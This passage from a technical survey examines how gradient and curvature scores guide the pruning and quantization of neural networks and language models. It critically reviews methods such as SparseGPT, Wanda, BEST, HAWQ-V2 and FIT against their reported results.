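In this setting, the vector Hg is almost exactly a constant multiple of the gradient. The absolute GraSP score is therefore SNIP's score times a constant. Using the Hessian changes the size of the scores but not their order, so the two methods delete the same weights.

The result depends on using a single example. With one example and one output, the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian has only one curved direction, and the gradient lies along it. With many examples there are many such directions with different curvatures, so Hg need not point the same way as g. The result also doesn't cover the original GraSP, which retains the sign of the score and so may delete weights that SNIP would keep.

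A graphon is a function that describes the pattern of connections in a graph as the graph grows without limit. Pham and colleagues prove that the connections kept by SNIP converge to a graphon as the network widens, with more connections kept between strong inputs and influential hidden units. Magnitude and random pruning keep the same share of connections everywhere, because the sizes of an untrained network's random weights contain no information about the data.

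### Curvature before training

Navarrete and colleagues computed the full Hessian of an untrained network with 12,577 parameters, then trained the network to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart. During training, the weights moved mainly along the directions in which the initial Hessian had the largest curvature.

They then pruned larger networks before training and trained the remaining parameters. The table gives the final percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 at 98 per cent sparsity. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

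| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 88.45 | 63.51 | 44.89 |
| Gradient alone | 89.03 | 63.12 | 44.43 |
| First-order (SNIP) | 89.86 | 64.51 | 47.54 |
| GraSP | 90.01 | 63.83 | 46.38 |
| Empirical Fisher times squared weight | 89.54 | 64.63 | 46.62 |
| Curvature times squared weight | 90.46 | 65.23 | 51.05 |

Navarrete and colleagues conclude in their summary that the empirical Fisher and Hutchinson's estimate both improve on first-order methods, but their measurements support this only for Hutchinson's estimate. Its lead over SNIP grows from 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.5 on Tiny ImageNet, while the empirical Fisher is behind SNIP on two of the three datasets and barely ahead on the other. The empirical Fisher did better in their experiment on the trained network, and they suggest that it matches the Hessian well only near convergence.

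On ImageNet, with the larger ResNet-50, pruning by curvature times squared weight gave accuracy 1.2 points higher than SNIP at 98 per cent sparsity but 0.9 points lower at 95 per cent, where its results varied by about two points between runs. At lower sparsity, any score could improve only a little on random pruning. On CIFAR-10, for example, randomly pruning 70 per cent of ResNet-18's weights lowered the final accuracy by less than a point.

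The stored statistics of batch normalisation caused problems here too. Pruning an untrained VGG19 to 95 per cent sparsity deleted whole layers under most of the scores, which left the network at chance accuracy. When the team first updated the stored means and variances by passing the training data through the network, without changing any weights, no layer was deleted, and SNIP's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 10 to 92 per cent. Without this step, a comparison of scores may mostly measure which ones happen to avoid deleting a layer.

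It is also unclear how accurate the curvature estimate has to be. At 95 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10, ranking weights by Hutchinson's estimate gave 91.3 per cent accuracy with one random vector and 91.1 per cent with 100. More vectors should give a better estimate for each weight, but they did not improve accuracy. The benefit of using curvature may come from broad differences, such as those between layers, which a rough estimate captures.

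## Experiments on pruning large language models

Retraining a language model with billions of parameters takes far more computation than retraining an image classifier. The first widely used methods for pruning large language models therefore remove weights in a single step without retraining, so the immediate increase in loss is not reduced afterward.

Most of the experiments below report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token (a word or a fragment of one). A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

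### SparseGPT and Wanda

The two standard one-step methods are SparseGPT, by Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh, and Wanda, by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, both from 2023. Both run a small sample of text through the model and prune each weight matrix separately. They are designed to keep each matrix's output close to what it was before, and they don't estimate the effect on the model's loss.

Consider one output unit, which multiplies each input x_j by a weight w_j and adds up the results. Let the error be half the squared change in this output, averaged over the tokens in the sample. Removing w_j alone changes the output by −w_j x_j, so

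error = ½ × w_j² × (average of x_j²)

The average of x_j² is the curvature of this error along w_j, so the formula is the diagonal curvature score from Optimal Brain Damage. The score is exact here because the error is quadratic in the weights and starts at its minimum of zero.

The interaction between two weights is the average of the product of their inputs. Much like Optimal Brain Surgeon, SparseGPT uses these interactions to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the ones that remain. The interactions form a table of curvatures that depends only on the inputs, so every output unit of a matrix shares it. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, the table has about 17 million entries, which is small enough to work with.

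Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights. It scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input over the sample. With N tokens, the squared norm is N times the average of x_j², so

Wanda's score = |w_j| × norm of x_j = √(2N × diagonal curvature score)

Wanda ranks the weights of a unit exactly as Optimal Brain Damage would if it were applied to the error in that unit's output, because the two scores differ only by a square root and a constant factor, which don't change the order. For example, a weight of 0.5 whose input is always 3 or −3 has a curvature score of 1.125, and a weight of 1 whose input is always 1 or −1 has a score of 0.5. Wanda would therefore remove the second weight, while magnitude pruning would remove the first. The curvature of this error depends only on the activations, the signals that pass between layers, so Wanda measures curvature even though papers often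 describe it as "activation-based".

*Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the square of Wanda's score in a similar way, but starts from the loss of the whole model. The derivation leaves out a factor, which is how sharply the loss curves as a unit's output changes. If this factor is unrelated to the inputs, it is the same for all the weights that feed one unit and doesn't affect their ranking. But it can differ between units and layers, so Wanda's score isn't a sound basis for deciding whether one layer should lose more weights than another.

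### Sharing the sparsity among layers

SparseGPT and Wanda normally remove the same share of weights from every layer. Jamshidi and Shvets (2026), in *PALS*, tried to improve on this by raising or lowering each layer's sparsity by at most five percentage points according to an importance score. Their own score is the 99th percentile of the layer's absolute activations, which is high when a few activations are very large. Within each layer, they use a version of Wanda's score to choose which weights to remove.

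One experiment compared five ways of distributing sparsity across the 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B when half the model's weights were pruned. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.33.

| How the sparsity is shared | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| By gradient norm | 47.32 |
| By first-order score, summed over the layer | 38.61 |
| At random, between 45 and 55 per cent | 24.37 |
| Equally | 12.92 |
| By activation percentile | 10.96 |

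Both gradient-based rules did worse than chance. Jamshidi and Shvets offer two explanations, which they call speculative. A layer may have a small gradient because training has brought it close to its minimum, so a gradient-based rule would prune it too heavily. Gradients also describe the effect of only very small changes to the weights, and removing half the weights is a large change.

Both explanations agree with the theory in earlier sections, but the second explains only why the gradient would be uninformative, and an uninformative score should do about as well as a random one. To do much worse than random, the gradient norm would have to be high in the layers that matter least, and only the first explanation could account for that.

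### How far to trust the comparison

The results for equal sharing and the activation percentile come from eight and nine runs, with standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.59, so the difference between them is unlikely to be chance. The other three rows come from single runs. The paper also gives 45.23 in another table for what appears to be the same gradient-norm test. That two-point gap is too small to change the ordering, but several other results are hard to reconcile with the ordering.

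Jamshidi and Shvets also loosened the limit on how far a layer's sparsity could change, while still using activation percentiles. With a limit of 20 points, some layers lost 70 per cent of their weights and perplexity rose to 31.58. In the gradient-norm test, no layer should have lost more than 55 per cent, yet perplexity was 47.32. Either the model is extremely sensitive to which layers lose a few extra weights, or the gradient test didn't apply the same limit.

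The printed formula also contradicts the text. It adds a layer's standardised importance to its target sparsity, which would prune important layers more heavily rather than more lightly. This may be only a misprint. But if the code followed the formula, the test pruned the layers with the largest gradients most heavily, and its poor result would be some evidence that gradients do measure importance.

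The baseline is also weak. Equal sharing raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B from 5.33 to 12.92, but that of Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, only from 4.74 to 6.31. The activation rule gave no improvement on Mistral-7B and almost none on LLaMA-3-8B. Jamshidi and Shvets suggest that newer models spread their work more evenly over the layers. Alternatively, part of the gain on LLaMA-2-7B may come from repairing damage specific to their setup. Their repeated runs differ only in how the code breaks ties between equal scores, which should rarely matter, yet perplexity varied noticeably.

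Their version of Wanda may contribute to this, since it multiplies each weight by the average absolute value of its input instead of the input's norm. Suppose one input takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, and another is always 1.5. The average absolute values are 1 and 1.5, but the root mean squares, which determine the output error from removing a weight, are 2 and 1.5. The average underrates inputs that are usually small but occasionally very large, and large language models have many of these.

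When the team used the average activation to share out the sparsity, perplexity was 13.78, slightly worse than with equal sharing. When they used the maximum or a percentile from the 90th upwards, it was between 10.11 and 11.42. Curvature of the output error is an average of squares, so it also gives large weight to rare, large inputs. A rule based on that curvature might have done as well as a high percentile, but the team didn't test one, so it is misleading to read the table as a contest between activations and curvature.

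These results aren't direct evidence about single weights, because the experiment used the gradient only to set how many weights each layer lost and used the version of Wanda's score to select which ones. They are a reason not to divide sparsity among layers by raw gradient norm without checking the result, but they don't establish that gradients are worse than random in general.

### A gain that divides by curvature

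Amaefuna, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation*, propose a layer score that does include curvature. If g is the layer's gradient, H its block of the Hessian, I the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and τ a small positive number, the gain is

gᵀ(H + τI)⁻¹g

For a layer with a single weight, whose curvature is h, the gain is g²/(h + τ). Half the gain is the largest decrease in loss that the quadratic approximation predicts from updating that layer alone, with τ penalizing long steps.

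This score can reverse the ranking by gradient norm. Suppose one layer has a gradient of 4 and a curvature of 16, and another has a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 1. With τ close to zero, the gains are 1 and 4, so the second layer ranks first despite its smaller gradient. With τ = 100, the gains are about 0.14 and 0.04, so the first layer ranks first, as it does by gradient norm.

Amaefuna and colleagues measured how closely the two rankings agree in an eight-layer network small enough to compute the gain directly. The Spearman correlation between the gain and the gradient norm was 0.61 with τ = 0.001 and 0.93 with τ = 2. The diagonal of the Fisher information correlated less strongly with the gain at every setting, between 0.21 and 0.48.

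They use the gain to decide which layers should receive extra parameters and which should lose weights. It suits the first purpose better because it estimates how much further training of a layer could lower the loss, not how much the layer already contributes. This possible reduction in loss is the same quantity as the last term in the formula of Tresp and colleagues for networks that stopped training early. In the earlier example with weights a and b, the gain with τ close to zero is 0.00001 for a and 0.025 for b, so a rule based on it would remove a first, even though removing a raises the loss 133 times as much as removing b. High curvature lowers this gain but raises the diagonal curvature score, so two "curvature-aware" methods can select different weights for removal.

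In their tests on language models, Amaefuna and colleagues replaced the gain with an existing influence score that is easier to compute, so the tests don't settle whether the gain works for pruning. The team compared its rule for turning scores into a sparsity for each layer with the rule that originally came with the influence score, pruning half the weights and averaging accuracy over seven benchmarks.

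| Model and way of choosing weights | New rule (%) | Original rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, magnitude | 56.23 | 56.41 |
| Mistral-7B, Wanda | 58.63 | 58.67 |
| Mistral-7B, SparseGPT | 60.18 | 60.18 |
| Gemma-7B, magnitude | 33.34 | 32.91 |
| Gemma-7B, Wanda | 49.47 | 52.30 |
| Gemma-7B, SparseGPT | 49.22 | 50.79 |

The near ties on Mistral-7B are unsurprising, because no layer could lose more than 51 per cent of its weights when the target was 50 per cent.

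A separate test, which did include the gradient norm, added trainable parameters to Mistral-7B instead of removing weights. Average accuracy over five tasks was 82.1 per cent when the gradient norm decided which layers received more parameters, 83.1 per cent with the new rule and 83.5 per cent when every layer received the same number. Using the gradient norm was slightly worse than treating all layers equally, but it did not fail nearly as badly as in the pruning experiment of Jamshidi and Shvets.

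### Gradual pruning to 95 per cent and beyond

Jang and colleagues reintroduced retraining, using about 524 million tokens of text. Their method, BEST, removes the weights with the lowest diagonal curvature scores, which it computes using Adam's running average of squared gradients as the curvature. It ranks the weights of all layers in one list, so the scores determine how many weights each layer loses.

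The pruning is spread over the first half of training, in 50 rounds of 40 steps each. After a share p of this phase, the sparsity is

final sparsity × (1 − (1 − p)³)

When the final sparsity is 95 per cent, the model loses 26 per cent of its weights in the first tenth of the pruning phase and 83 per cent by the halfway point. Removing most of the weights early leaves many training steps for the later removals, which do more damage.

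The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B, which was 5.47 before pruning. For the first three columns of results, the team pruned the model in one step and then retrained it on the same number of tokens.

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.72 | 8.06 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 13.18 | 15.61 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 20.52 | 21.87 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | 50.40 | 44.52 | 35.53 | 19.67 |

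At 70 per cent sparsity, perplexity before retraining was 26 with SparseGPT, 70 with Wanda and about 44,000 with magnitude pruning. After retraining, magnitude pruning was level with SparseGPT and ahead of Wanda. Feng and colleagues found, mainly in image networks, that the initial damage is only weakly related to the final result, and this evidently also holds in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

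At 70 per cent sparsity, BEST's perplexity is only 0.2 lower than that of retrained magnitude pruning, and the two models' average accuracy on seven benchmarks is almost the same, at 52.1 and 52.2 per cent. At 95 per cent sparsity, BEST has far lower perplexity but only modestly higher accuracy, at 39.7 against 37.9 per cent.

Low perplexity hides some of the damage from pruning. When Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B to 70 per cent sparsity, its perplexity rose only from 6.93 to 9.00, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 88 to 28 per cent. At 90 per cent sparsity, it solved about 2 per cent of them. Pruning by an importance score that preserves the average loss on general text doesn't necessarily preserve multi-step reasoning.

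### Separating the score from the schedule

BEST differs from the one-step methods in its score, its gradual schedule and its single ranking of all the weights. To isolate the effect of the score, Jang and colleagues tested three scores with the same schedule and retraining on OPT-125M, a much smaller language model. "Separate" means every layer lost the same share of weights, and "joint" means all the weights were ranked together. The numbers are perplexities.

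| Score | 70%, separate | 70%, joint | 90%, separate | 90%, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 32.44 | 34.54 | 47.62 | 54.79 |
| First-order | 36.61 | 36.49 | 56.32 | 54.30 |
| Curvature | 31.28 | 30.77 | 44.49 | 43.84 |

With separate rankings, the curvature score beats magnitude by about 4 per cent at 70 per cent sparsity and 7 per cent at 90. The two rows differ only in the score used, so this is the study's cleanest evidence that curvature helps to choose which weights to prune.

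The first-order score does clearly worse than magnitude in separate rankings. This may be partly because the team computed it from Adam's running average of the gradient. That average comes mostly from the latest ten or so training steps, and positive and negative gradients cancel in it. The curvature score is less noisy because it averages squared gradients, which can't cancel, over about a thousand steps.

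Joint ranking makes magnitude worse and the other two scores slightly better in every column. Some of the model's matrices have smaller weights than others, and magnitude pruning removed nearly all the weights from two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In Jamshidi and Shvets's experiment, distributing sparsity by first-order score tripled the perplexity, while here it lowered perplexity from 56.32 to 54.30 at 90 per cent sparsity. The later experiment retrained a much smaller model, so the two results can both be right, but distributing sparsity this way does not always fail.

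On LLaMA-2-7B, the team instead removed the schedule, applying BEST's score in a single step and then retraining the model as before. At 70 per cent sparsity, this raised perplexity by only 0.01. At 90 per cent, perplexity rose from 11.60 to 14.11, which is worse than the 13.18 for retrained magnitude pruning. At 99 per cent, it rose from 19.67 to 28.35, which is still much better than every one-step method in the earlier table.

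At 90 per cent sparsity, the curvature score had no advantage on this model without the gradual schedule. Jang and colleagues didn't report gradual magnitude pruning on LLaMA-2-7B, so it is unclear how much of BEST's lead on that model comes from curvature. On the small model, the shape of the schedule mattered as much as the score. When pruning by curvature removed an equal share of the original weights in each round, perplexity at 90 per cent sparsity was 47.51, close to the 47.62 that magnitude pruning achieved with the better schedule.

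Recomputing the empirical Fisher from up to 2,048 passages at each round gave no consistent improvement over Adam's average, so the accuracy of the curvature estimate seems to matter little. The amount of retraining matters a great deal. With retraining on 67 million tokens from a different collection of text, BEST reached a perplexity of 24.34 at 95 per cent sparsity, compared with 13.48 in the main experiment.

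### Gradients from the start of fine-tuning

Gradients are a more natural measure when a model is about to learn a new task. *GradPruner* uses gradients from the first 1 per cent of training on the task to choose whole layers to remove. It squares each weight's gradient, averages over the steps and adds up the results for each layer. The sum has the form of the trace of the empirical Fisher and doesn't include the size of the weights.

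To save memory, the method replaces the gradients of the model's own weights with a substitute computed using LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it. The method multiplies the gradients of these two matrices and treats the product as the gradient of the original matrix. For a single weight w, LoRA would train a and b in w + ba. If the gradient of w is g, the gradients of b and a are ga and gb, and their product is g²ab. This product increases with the size of the true gradient, but it also depends on how far a and b are from zero.

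The main test removed 13 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then trained the remaining model on each of eight tasks. The average score was 0.782, compared with 0.784 for the full model after the same training. The best of the other pruning methods scored 0.750. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.777 after training on the same tasks.

Most of the method's lead over other pruning methods comes from a merging step after it selects which layers to remove. For three of the removed layers, it adds the most important weights to the layer before if their signs match. Without merging, the score fell to 0.741, in the same range as the other methods. The paper doesn't test another way of choosing the layers, so its results can't isolate the gradient's contribution.

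There is indirect evidence that the gradients carry useful information. On one task, accuracy was 0.939 when gradients were collected for 1 per cent of the training steps, 0.929 for 0.05 per cent, and 0.911 for 0.02 per cent. If the scores had no bearing on the result, estimating them less well shouldn't have lowered accuracy. But the scores also determine which weights the method merges, so the decline may not come only from a worse choice of layers.

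A high score here means that training on the new task would change the layer a lot. Keeping such layers makes sense if training follows, since they would adapt most. This criterion differs from how much removing a layer would damage the existing model, which the experiment doesn't measure.

### The data behind the gradients

The text used to compute a score can matter more than the choice of formula. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* prunes attention heads and feed-forward channels from instruction-tuned Llama models by first-order score, with gradients calculated from as few as 32 examples. In one comparison, the examples came from school mathematics problems, books or both. The table gives the percentage of new mathematics problems that the pruned model solved without retraining, compared with 72.3 per cent for the intact model.

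| Share removed | Mathematics | Books | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.8 | 18.7 | 67.5 |
| 30% | 50.6 | 4.2 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

Within each row, the score and the number of parameters removed are the same, so the differences come entirely from the data. Gradients on book text evidently gave low scores to units that the model needs for these problems. Some of the drop in performance came from failing to answer at all. With half of each layer's units removed, the model pruned with book text gave repetitive or incoherent output on about half the problems, compared with a tenth for the model pruned with mathematics problems.

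The effect persisted through retraining, but the retraining used only 1.5 million tokens per dataset and improved average scores by just about one percentage point. The initial choice might have mattered less with the hundreds of millions of tokens that Jang and colleagues used.

The study also found that a first-order score worked no better when retraining minimised the same loss that the score estimates. It tested two losses, one based on predicting the next token and the other on imitating a larger model. Average accuracy was 38.7 per cent when scoring and retraining used the same loss and 39.3 per cent when they used different losses, a difference well within chance.

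The study also recomputed each surviving unit's score after pruning and compared the new ranking with the old one. Spearman's correlation between the rankings was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10 per cent of the units were pruned, and 0.69 to 0.77 after 50 per cent. The pattern was similar for the first-order score and for the mean squared gradient. Units in the middle of the ranking moved the most.

Part of this decline occurs because the units left after removing the lowest-scoring half have more similar scores, so small changes can reorder them more easily. The scores also go out of date as a model is pruned, which favours recomputing them along the way. BEST recomputes them 50 times, but it also retrains the model between rounds, and its experiments don't separate the benefit of recomputing from that of retraining.

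## Experiments on reducing numerical precision

Pruning deletes some weights, while quantization keeps them all but stores each one with fewer bits. Eight bits allow a weight to take 256 values, and four bits allow 16. To quantize a trained network, software rounds each weight to a nearby allowed value.

Networks tolerate only limited rounding. In *Mixed Precision Post Training Quantization of Neural Networks with Sensitivity Guided Search* (2023), Schaefer, Guo and colleagues reduced both the weights and the activations of ResNet-50 from 16 bits to 8, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.9 to 76.6 per cent. At 4 bits, it fell to 0.1 per cent.

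Mixed precision gives more bits to the layers that need them. A 50-layer network with four possible precisions per layer has about 10³⁰ ways to assign the bits, so engineers use a score to estimate how much rounding each layer would reduce the network's accuracy.

### Why rounding suits slope and curvature

Slope and curvature describe the loss near the trained weights, and rounding usually moves the weights only a short distance. At 4 bits there are 16 allowed values. If they are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the gap between them is 2/15, or about 0.133, so rounding to the nearest value moves a weight in that range by at most about 0.067. Removing a weight of 0.5 sets it to zero, which moves it by 0.5.

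Removal and rounding also differ in the direction they move weights. Removal moves every weight towards zero, so the slope terms can all have the same sign. After training with simple weight decay, for example, the slope term for removing a weight is λw², which is never negative. Rounding moves some weights up and others down, so their slope terms tend to cancel. The curvature terms contain the square of each rounding error, so they add up wherever the curvature is positive.

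Suppose a million weights each have a slope of 0.001, a curvature of 0.01 and a rounding error of 0.01 in a random direction. The slope terms would add up to 10 if every error raised the loss, but with random directions they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.01 in size. The curvature terms add up to 0.5 whatever the directions, so curvature accounts for most of the change in loss even though training has not quite reached a minimum.

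### The expected cost of rounding

Let e_i be the rounding error of weight i. The second-order expansion gives

change in loss ≈ sum of g_i e_i + ½ × sum of H_ij e_i e_j

where the second sum covers all pairs of weights. Zandonati, Pol and colleagues (2022), in *FIT*, assume that the errors average zero and that the errors of different weights are uncorrelated. The slope terms then average zero, as do the products of two different weights' errors. Only the squared errors remain, and their average is the error variance σ_i²:

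expected rise in loss = ½ × sum of h_i σ_i²

If rounding gives all the weights in a layer the same error variance σ², the expected rise in loss is ½σ² times the trace of the layer's Hessian. Rounding to evenly spaced values with a gap of s gives a variance of about s²/12. Each extra bit roughly halves the gap, so it divides the expected rise by about four. Zandonati and colleagues use the Fisher information in place of the Hessian.

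The Hessian of the earlier network that adds u and v has a trace of 4. If each weight has an error of 0.1 with a random sign, the loss rises by 0.04 when the signs match and does not change when they differ. The average increase is 0.02, which equals ½ × 0.01 × 4. The interaction between the weights does not affect this average, although it doubled the increase in loss from removing both weights.

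Suppose two layers of equal size, A and B, have traces of 100 and 4, and both allow values from −1 to 1. The table compares three ways to allocate an average of 6 bits per weight.

| Bits for A and B | Expected rise from A | Expected rise from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 0.0042 | 0.0002 | 0.0044 |
| 8 and 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0030 | 0.0032 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.0741 | 0.00001 | 0.0741 |

Reducing precision degrades the network 23 times as much when the extra bits go to the wrong layer as when they go to the right one. Giving them to the right layer has a much smaller advantage over sharing them equally among the layers.

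*KronQ* (2026), a method for quantizing language models, applies the same rule to each weight matrix. Existing methods often estimate the trace from the matrix's inputs alone, so, like Wanda, they don't account for how strongly the loss responds to its outputs. *KronQ* multiplies the input trace by a second trace, computed from the gradients of the loss with respect to the outputs, and reports lower perplexity for the same number of bits.

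### From the largest eigenvalue to the trace

An early method called HAWQ ranked layers by the largest eigenvalue of their Hessians. Its successor, *HAWQ-V2* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2019), illustrates the weakness of this measure with two functions, 100x² + y² and 100x² + 99y². The largest eigenvalue is 200 for both, but moving x and y from zero to 0.1 raises the first function by 1.01 and the second by 1.99. The average eigenvalues, 101 and 199, are proportional to these increases.

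Dong and colleagues therefore use the average eigenvalue, which is the trace divided by the number of weights. They prove that if rounding moves two layers' weights by the same total distance, rounding the layer with the smaller average increases the loss no more than rounding the other. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero and that the rounding error is spread equally over all the eigenvectors.

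If every weight has the same error, the weights of a larger layer move further in total, so the layer's total Hessian trace matters. The full *HAWQ-V2* score accounts for this by multiplying the average trace by the squared total distance the weights move. Ranking layers by average trace alone would underrate large layers.

Using Hutchinson's estimate, the team computed traces for all 54 layers of ResNet-50 in 30 minutes on four processors. They compressed the network to 8 megabytes with 75.8 per cent accuracy. But they retrained their networks after choosing the number of bits for each layer, and good final accuracy doesn't establish that the score ranked the layers correctly.

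### Rank correlation with final accuracy

Zandonati and colleagues tested their score on many networks. For each layer, the score multiplies the trace of the empirical Fisher by the expected squared rounding error, then adds up the results for weights and activations. On four ImageNet classifiers, the Fisher and Hessian traces followed similar patterns across the layers, but the Fisher trace took far less computation. Rakshit and colleagues later found the same similarity between the traces in a spiking network.

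In each of four experiments, the team trained 100 small classifiers with randomly chosen precisions and applied the rounding during training. The table gives the rank correlation between each of three measures and final accuracy.

| Dataset | Batch normalisation | Full score | Rounding error alone | Range of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
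| MNIST digits | Yes | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| MNIST digits | No | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The score predicts accuracy well, but much of that success doesn't depend on the Fisher information. A network with more bits has smaller rounding errors and usually higher accuracy, so the expected error alone reaches 0.60 to 0.85. Including the Fisher information adds 0.03 to 0.20. Comparing networks with the same total number of bits would be a harder test of whether the score can identify sensitive layers.

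*From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) found that the predicted damage from reducing precision depended far more on the number of bits than on the layer, even though the Hessian trace varied 41-fold between the layers of GPT-2 and 135-fold between those of Mistral. The predicted damage rose steeply below 4 bits in both models.

The correlation remained after training with the rounding in place, whereas Feng and colleagues found almost none in larger networks after pruning and retraining. How much the damage varied between networks may explain part of the difference. Choosing precisions at random produces networks that range from lightly to heavily rounded, while Feng and colleagues mostly compared networks that had lost the same share of filters.

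### Searching without a good ordering

Schaefer and colleagues tested how far they could shrink a model without retraining its weights and still keep 99 or 99.9 per cent of its original accuracy. They ordered the layers by Hessian trace, by the size of the rounding error, by the damage from adding random noise to each layer, or at random.

They then tried two searches. A bisection search looks for a cutoff in the ordered list and quantizes every layer before it. A greedy search quantizes the layers one at a time and undoes any change that lowers accuracy below the target. The table gives the final size of BERT as a percentage of its 16-bit size. BERT is a language model, used here to answer questions about a passage.

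| Order of layers | Bisection, 99% target | Bisection, 99.9% | Greedy, 99% | Greedy, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.3 | 92.1 | 53.2 | 69.1 |
| Hessian trace | 72.6 | 81.1 | 49.9 | 68.4 |
| Added noise | 54.8 | 81.4 | 55.2 | 72.1 |
| Rounding error | 88.2 | 93.8 | 70.9 | 78.3 |

With the greedy search, the Hessian trace gives the smallest models, but its advantage over a random order is smaller than the variation between random orders. With bisection, which depends more on the ordering, the Hessian trace does much worse than a random order at the 99 per cent target. On ResNet-50, nearly every combination reduces the model to about half its original size. Schaefer and colleagues conclude that a greedy search provides most of the benefit without any sensitivity measure.

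*Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (Schaefer, Lambert-Shirzad and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, attributes the poor bisection results to interactions between layers. The team quantized every pair of layers, measured how much higher the loss was than when only the worse of the two was quantized, and added these excesses to the Hessian score. With a target of 99.99 per cent, BERT shrank to 72 per cent of its size instead of 96 per cent. At 99 per cent, the sizes were closer, at 47 and 49 per cent, and the small image classifier MobileNetV2 was larger with the new score, though slightly faster.

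The correction includes both interactions between layers and the damage from each layer separately. Suppose quantizing one layer raises the loss by 0.1, quantizing another raises it by 0.2, and the two don't interact. Quantizing both raises the loss by 0.3, which is still 0.1 more than quantizing the worse layer alone. Some of the improvement may come from measuring this separate damage directly instead of predicting it from curvature.

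### A Fisher score for language models

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FAMPWQ*, score each weight matrix of a language model by how much rounding it to 4 bits changes its Fisher information. They compute the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix before and after rounding, then divide the size of the change by the size of the original diagonal.

On LLaMA-7B, the Pearson correlation between this score and the measured rise in perplexity was between 0.61 and 0.92, depending on the type of matrix. The p-values imply about 128 data points for each type, but the model has only 32 matrices of each type, so the points may not be independent.

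In a separate comparison, the correlation was 0.91 for the Fisher score and 0.42 for weight magnitude. When the team assigned an average of 3.5 bits, perplexity rose by 0.42 using the Fisher score, 0.85 using magnitude and 1.19 using random assignment. Assigning bits by the measured rises themselves increased perplexity by 0.34.

These results support the score as a guide to which matrices need more bits. The comparison leaves out the gradient norm and ordinary curvature measures such as the Hessian trace and the Fisher at the original weights. The score may still reflect curvature indirectly, since rounding changes the gradient by roughly the Hessian times the rounding error.

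Computing the score requires rounding each matrix and calculating gradients, but once a matrix is rounded, the rise in perplexity can be measured directly by running the model. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) also runs the rounded model, without using gradients or curvature, and measures how much rounding a layer changes the model's output probabilities. At 8 bits, this measure had an average Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the rise in perplexity, compared with 0.76 for a simpler signal-to-noise ratio.

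### Four bits and below

In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rounded Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits, which raised the loss by 0.100. The slope term of the Taylor expansion predicted a change of only 0.0009, and their Fisher-based curvature term predicted −0.00006. They conclude that rounding had moved the weights too far for the expansion to be accurate.

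Their own measurements suggest a different explanation. They also moved the weights only part of the way to their rounded values. If the loss is a parabola along this path, subtracting the slope term from the change in loss and dividing by the square of the distance should give the same number at every distance.

| Share of the full change | Measured rise | Rise minus slope term | Divided by the share squared |
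|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000181 | 0.0000092 | 0.092 |
| 5% | 0.000273 | 0.000228 | 0.091 |
| 10% | 0.00100 | 0.00091 | 0.091 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

The last column is nearly constant, so an accurate curvature term would have predicted more than 90 per cent of the rise. The error comes mainly from the Fisher estimate, which is about 1,500 times too small and has the wrong sign because of a minus in the paper's formula. Averaging the gradient over a whole passage before squaring it may explain the small size, since this shrinks the estimate in the same way as a large batch does.

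Interactions between layers were modest. Rounding each of the 16 layers separately gave rises that add up to 0.093, compared with 0.100 for rounding them all together. Lee and colleagues tested two pairs of layers in LLaMA-7B at 3 bits and found that the separate rises predicted the joint rise to within 0.1 per cent. The two results are compatible, because small interactions can add up over the 120 pairs of layers in a 16-layer model.

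Gradient and curvature scores are less reliable at lower precision. In *ScaleBITS*, Li, Chou and colleagues (2026) rounded Gemma2-9B to 3 bits, restored one layer at a time to 16 bits, and measured the change in loss. First-order and second-order scores computed at the original weights both failed to rank the layers correctly. The gradient at the rounded weights, multiplied by the change in each weight, ranked them correctly but overestimated the change in loss.

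Modelling the loss as a parabola explains the overestimate. If a weight with curvature h is a distance e from its minimum, the slope is he. Extrapolating that slope predicts that restoring the weight will lower the loss by he², which is twice the true decrease. As with pruning, the gradient becomes informative once the model has left its minimum. At the rounded weights, it also includes the effects of errors in all the other layers. *SignRoundV2* (2025) also uses the slope at the rounded weights, and *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) finds that the slope becomes significant as errors accumulate during quantization.

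### From rounding to removal

Li and colleagues point out that giving a weight zero bits amounts to pruning it. Pruning is therefore the extreme case of quantization, but a score that works at 8 or 4 bits may not work at zero, because pruning always changes a weight by its full size. Zandonati and colleagues checked that nearly all rounding errors in one of their experiments were smaller than the weights, and left 1-bit and 2-bit precision to future work.

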